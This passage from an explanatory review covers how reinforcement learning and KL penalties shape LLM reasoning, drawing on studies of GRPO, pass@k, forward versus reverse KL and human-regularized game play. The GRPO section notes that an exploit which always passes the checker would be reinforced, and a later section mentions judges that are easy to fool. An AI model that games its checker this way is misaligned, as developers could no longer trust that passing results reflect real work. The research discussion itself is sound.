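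This study is unusual because it separates good novelty from bad. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so a model could earn it even with an invalid step. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step against the rules. They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains the model to imitate only the successful attempts. The simpler method produced many more invalid steps, while reinforcement learning increasingly favored valid ones.

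The reason is that GRPO also learns from failures. In a simplified version of the algorithm, a step becomes more or less common in proportion to

share of successes that contain it − share of failures that contain it.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 1 of the successes and 6 of the 12 failures. GRPO makes the step less common because it appears in 25% of successes and 50% of failures. The simpler method imitates the whole successful attempt, including the invalid step. But GRPO protects only against invalid steps that usually lead to failure. An exploit that always passes the check, like the broken timer, appears only in successes, so GRPO would reinforce it along with the new algorithm.

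Other results from 2026 fall between the two positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after brief training. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, though the paper adds that longer training can bring modest real improvements in reasoning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned from examples to solve problems forward, backward or both ways. Reinforcement learning taught the model that knew both methods to pick the right one for each problem, but did not teach the others the method they lacked.

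Cai and colleagues expanded what models could solve, but with help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

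The two sides have mostly tested different things. Yue and Wu used standard benchmarks, where the base models could already solve many problems given enough attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues built tasks whose parts the model knew but whose solutions it almost never produced. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that training mainly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence. The models tested were all far smaller than the leading ones, which may have more parts to combine.

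Pass@*k* is also a poor measure of discovery because it records whether a model solves a problem, not how. A model would get no credit for finding a much better method for a problem it could already solve, or for replacing a lucky guess with a proof.

### How much of the loss comes from the penalty

The KL penalty can't be the main reason trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty when they compared six training algorithms, and the trained models' single-attempt accuracy was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts. As training continued, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. But the penalty may add to the loss. In a separate test, adding one with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and greatly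 reduced pass@128.

*Scaling Up RL* found that a penalty of 0.0001 helped preserve the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the two studies measured different things. *Scaling Up RL* measured the entropy of each token choice, which can rise even as the model's final answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL raised average token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

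In theory, a KL penalty can preserve unusual valid strategies. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without one collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most common at the start. Suppose the base model solves a problem with a standard method 9% of the time and with an unusual one 0.1% of the time. Without a penalty, the unusual method would disappear. With an ideal penalty that is very small but nonzero, both methods keep their relative odds, so the trained model uses them 98.9% and 1.1% of the time, respectively.

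*SAGE* (2026) treats the same arithmetic as a defect, because the common method still crowds out the rare one. The rare method has become 11 times as common as before, but someone who draws a few samples will probably still not see it. If it is much better than the standard method in a way the checker doesn't score, training does not push the policy to favor it, with or without a penalty.

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, attribute the lost capability to the direction of the penalty. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the new policy's answers and penalizes those that were rare under the reference policy. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers and penalizes those that the new policy has made rarer. Suppose the program-speeding system gives the new algorithm half the time and otherwise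 behaves as before. The reverse KL divergence is about 3.9 nats, but the forward one is only about 0.7. Forward KL therefore penalizes new behavior much less, as long as the old behavior remains available, and this applies equally to the new algorithm and the exploit.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with each kind of penalty and tested them on AIME problems. Their full method also weakens the reference policy's influence where rewards are low. The table shows pass@1024.

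| Training | 3B, AIME 2024 | 3B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| Reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Forward KL | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Full method | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

The results favor forward KL overall, but not consistently. For the 7B model, it was the best choice on one year's problems and the worst on the other's. Each set has only about 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points. The objective also included a reward for variety.

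The claim that reverse KL confines a model to what its base can do looks too strong. Deng and colleagues also looked at the problems that the base model had failed in all 2,048 attempts. Models trained with reverse KL solved between 12.5% and 25% of these within 1,024 attempts, and those trained with the full method solved between 12.5% and 47.9%. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. The researchers also didn't train a model without a penalty, so the experiment can't show how much the usual penalty limits what a model can solve.

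The hybrid built by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a model can become more accurate without losing so much variety. When the trained model wrote 16 answers to a problem, they had only 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The hybrid was almost as accurate as the trained model on one attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Mixing whole answers from the two models did no better than the trained model alone. The hybrid is impractical because it has to run both models for every token. But if so few tokens account for most of the improvement, a penalty applied only to the other tokens might reduce capability very little.

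### When the reward is unreliable

Caution can affect capability differently when the checker makes mistakes. In the experiments on gradient regularization, a KL penalty lowered accuracy when a program checked the answers but raised it when the judge was easy to fool. A penalty can still do harm with a leaky checker, as it did in the multiplication task with separate leaks. Results for pessimism in offline control were also mixed.

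A penalty may only delay training collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied rewards based on a model's own confidence in its answers, which need no checker. Training on these rewards tends to collapse, for example into ever shorter responses. A KL penalty of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse in a 1.5B model.

The percentage of performance lost to caution therefore varies, and it is likely to be higher for developers who have to choose β using only the proxy.

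### Human play as a reference

Games let researchers separate the capability lost to caution from errors in the reward, because the rules define what counts as winning. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero entirely by self-play. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, a larger version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which was stronger than the Lee Sedol version and had begun its training with human games.

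These matches don't isolate the effect of human data, because the older programs also differed in other ways. A closer comparison in the same paper used the same network design for learning from human games and for learning from self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player defeated it within 24 hours of training. Human games gave the first network a better start, but a fixed requirement to play like humans would have capped playing strength at a low level.

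Staying close to human behavior can also improve performance. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a network that imitates human players and searched for better moves, with a KL penalty for departing from the network's choices. In chess and Go, this method played better than imitation alone and predicted human moves more accurately. Evidently, imitation misses some moves that strong players would find by thinking ahead. The gain is over imitation alone, so it is not evidence that the penalty would help a program as strong as AlphaGo Zero.

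The case for human-like play is stronger in Diplomacy. In the version without negotiation, seven players compete for territory but still have to cooperate through their moves. An agent trained from scratch by self-play developed a style that did not fit with that of agents trained on human games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead combined self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. They entered two versions of their agent in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both averaged a higher score than every other participant who played more than two games.

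A winning move in Go works whether or not the opponent understands it, but an unfamiliar move in Diplomacy can fail because the other players don't recognize it as an offer to cooperate. The human reference policy therefore contains information about which moves will succeed, and staying close to it can raise the true reward even though the rules of the game are clear.
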